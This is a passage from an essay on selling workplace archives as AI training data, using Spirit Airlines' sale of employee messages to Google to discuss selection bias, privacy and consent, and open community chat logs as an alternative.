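Public collections contain different conversations from those in providers' logs. *WildChat* (2024) gathered a million conversations from people who got free access to ChatGPT in exchange for sharing them. Its users knew that researchers could read their messages, so they had good reason not to paste in details of an employer's outage. Comparing WildChat with a provider's logs could show how much this matters, but only the provider could do it.

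### How the market selects

Each step between a workplace and a trained model can change the mix of material in the data. The likely effects for company archives are as follows.

| Step | Likely effect on the data |
| --- | --- |
| Firms sell when they close or need money | More businesses in trouble, and fewer successful firms that guard their methods |
| Staff record work done on a computer | More scheduling, billing and programming, and less manual skill |
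| Lawyers and workers exclude files | Fewer formal accounts of accidents and misconduct |
| An agent removes identifying details | Fewer unusual events and less context |
| A developer builds tasks with checkable results | Fewer disputes and dead ends |
| The buyer keeps the archive confidential | Outsiders can't measure the effects above |

Buying data from failed firms could make a model too pessimistic about business decisions, while excluding safety files could make it too optimistic about technical ones. The table can't show which effect is larger. To find out, someone would have to compare the final training set with the original archive, and the archive with the work it documents.

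The shortage of data about manual work would be hard to correct by buying more archives. Spirit employed mechanics and cabin crew, but a message about a repair seldom describes how the part felt when correctly seated. Collins's laser builders had the same problem with the position of a capacitor. Archives from a hundred software start-ups would add even less about such work, and if they all left out the same things, combining them would make estimates look more precise without reducing the bias.

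Successful firms may be missing from the market because their records are worth more to them than to a buyer. Nvidia, for example, used its design documents to train a model for its own engineers. A developer can pay a successful firm enough to sell, but the firm can still hold back the records that give it an advantage.

### The case for buying failed firms' records

The selection effects are a reason for caution with purchased archives, but they don't show that the archives are worse than the public web. Staff write most workplace messages to get something done and don't edit them into a success story afterwards. An archive can show that an engineer proposed the obvious fix, a colleague objected, the team tried it anyway and the outage got worse. A public account of the same incident might mention only the repair that finally worked.

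A company's failure is also weak evidence of the quality of most work done there. Vasile attributes Spirit's closure to a steep rise in jet fuel prices, which is unrelated to how well its mechanics maintained the aircraft or its programmers wrote the booking software. Similarly, a start-up with careful engineers can close because its investors withdrew.

A model can also learn from poor work if the archive shows how it turned out. But if a failing business cut maintenance staff, changed suppliers and raised prices all in its last few months, its messages may not show which decision did the damage. A model could then learn the wrong lesson from an accurate record.

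The strongest argument for buying these archives is that they may otherwise be lost. A closed company has no engineers left to answer questions, and its chat history may disappear when it stops paying for the account. Preserving the archive doesn't require selling it to one developer, but somebody has to pay to store and de-identify it.

### Consent and privacy

Kunkler and Tobin-Miyaji (2026) argue in *Spirit Airlines Is Selling Its Workers’ Data. That Can’t Fly* that Spirit's employees, who wrote their messages to run an airline, couldn't have expected the messages to be used to train an AI model. They warn that chats can reveal health problems, family matters or efforts to organize against management, and that a market for such records gives employers an incentive to collect more. Both are lawyers at EPIC, a privacy organization that filed a brief against the sale.

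Google replied that it didn't want personal information and would receive only records that an independent firm had de-identified. Spirit had to raise money for its creditors. According to Hong, the flight attendants were also still owed vacation and sick pay, but their union described the data sale as an added insult, not a way to get paid.

The settlement addressed some of the objections. The original agreement let Google alone nominate the firm that would remove identifying details. Under the new terms, an independent agent chosen in consultation with the unions checks that those details have been removed, as Shepardson reported in *Google agrees to additional privacy protections in Spirit Airlines data sale* (2026). Google must also keep the records confidential in a secure environment and may not try to re-identify anyone.

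Spirit's workers still had not individually agreed to the sale. Union members and staff discovered the plan in a bankruptcy filing, according to CWA District 2-13's *AFA-CWA Raises Alarm Over Personal Data Auction*. People outside Spirit, such as suppliers and airport staff, presumably wrote many of the emails too, and they had no union negotiating for them.

A promise not to re-identify people also offers limited protection, because the risk grows with each copy of the data. The original agreement let Google pass the de-identified data to others who accepted the same terms. Arjun Bhatnagar, who runs a privacy company, told Smalley that someone always finds a way to connect the records when such a dataset is copied, licensed or breached, though "always" is too strong.

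The sale could also affect future archives. Employees who expect a buyer to read their chat may discuss delicate subjects by phone instead, leaving no record. No study has measured this effect, but it is plausible, and neither Google nor Spirit would bear the loss. The flight attendants' union now plans to seek contractual protection from its other employers, so later archives may come with more exclusions.

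### Opening archives instead of selling them

Some communities publish their chat themselves. Volunteers maintain a public log of Clojurians, a Slack workspace for users of the programming language Clojure. The log copies public channels to web pages that search engines, researchers and every AI developer can read. Users of Lean, a language for writing computer-checked proofs, also publish an archive of their Zulip chats.

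Any researcher can use an open log to count how often people report failures, compare the log with a public corpus and check a model trained on it. A seller's archive might contain franker discussion, but nobody outside the deal can verify that.

Another option is to move discussions worth keeping back to a forum, where writers tend to explain more of the background, and to use chat for quick questions. The drawback is that someone has to write the longer explanation.

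Releasing private data openly doesn't solve the privacy problem. In 2003, US regulators published emails from the energy company Enron after investigating its role in an energy crisis. The version that researchers commonly use contains about half a million messages from roughly 150 people, mostly senior managers. Enron's staff never agreed to the release, which exposed private details. The archive's keepers later removed some of these details at employees' request.

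Spirit's archive has about 200 times as many emails as Enron's, but the Enron collection has been more useful for public research because anyone can examine what it contains and whose messages are missing. It is also a labeled source in the Pile, the corpus that Longpre and colleagues altered in their training experiments, so a developer can measure the effect of leaving it out.

A community can avoid the worst problem with the Enron emails by announcing the log in advance, covering only public channels and letting people remove their messages. People will then write with strangers in mind, so the log will probably contain fewer confessions than a company's private chat. It may still include the engineer's warning about the obvious fix, since the engineer can give that warning without naming the employer or the date of the outage. Only the companies that tried the fix could provide a complete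 count of how often it failed.
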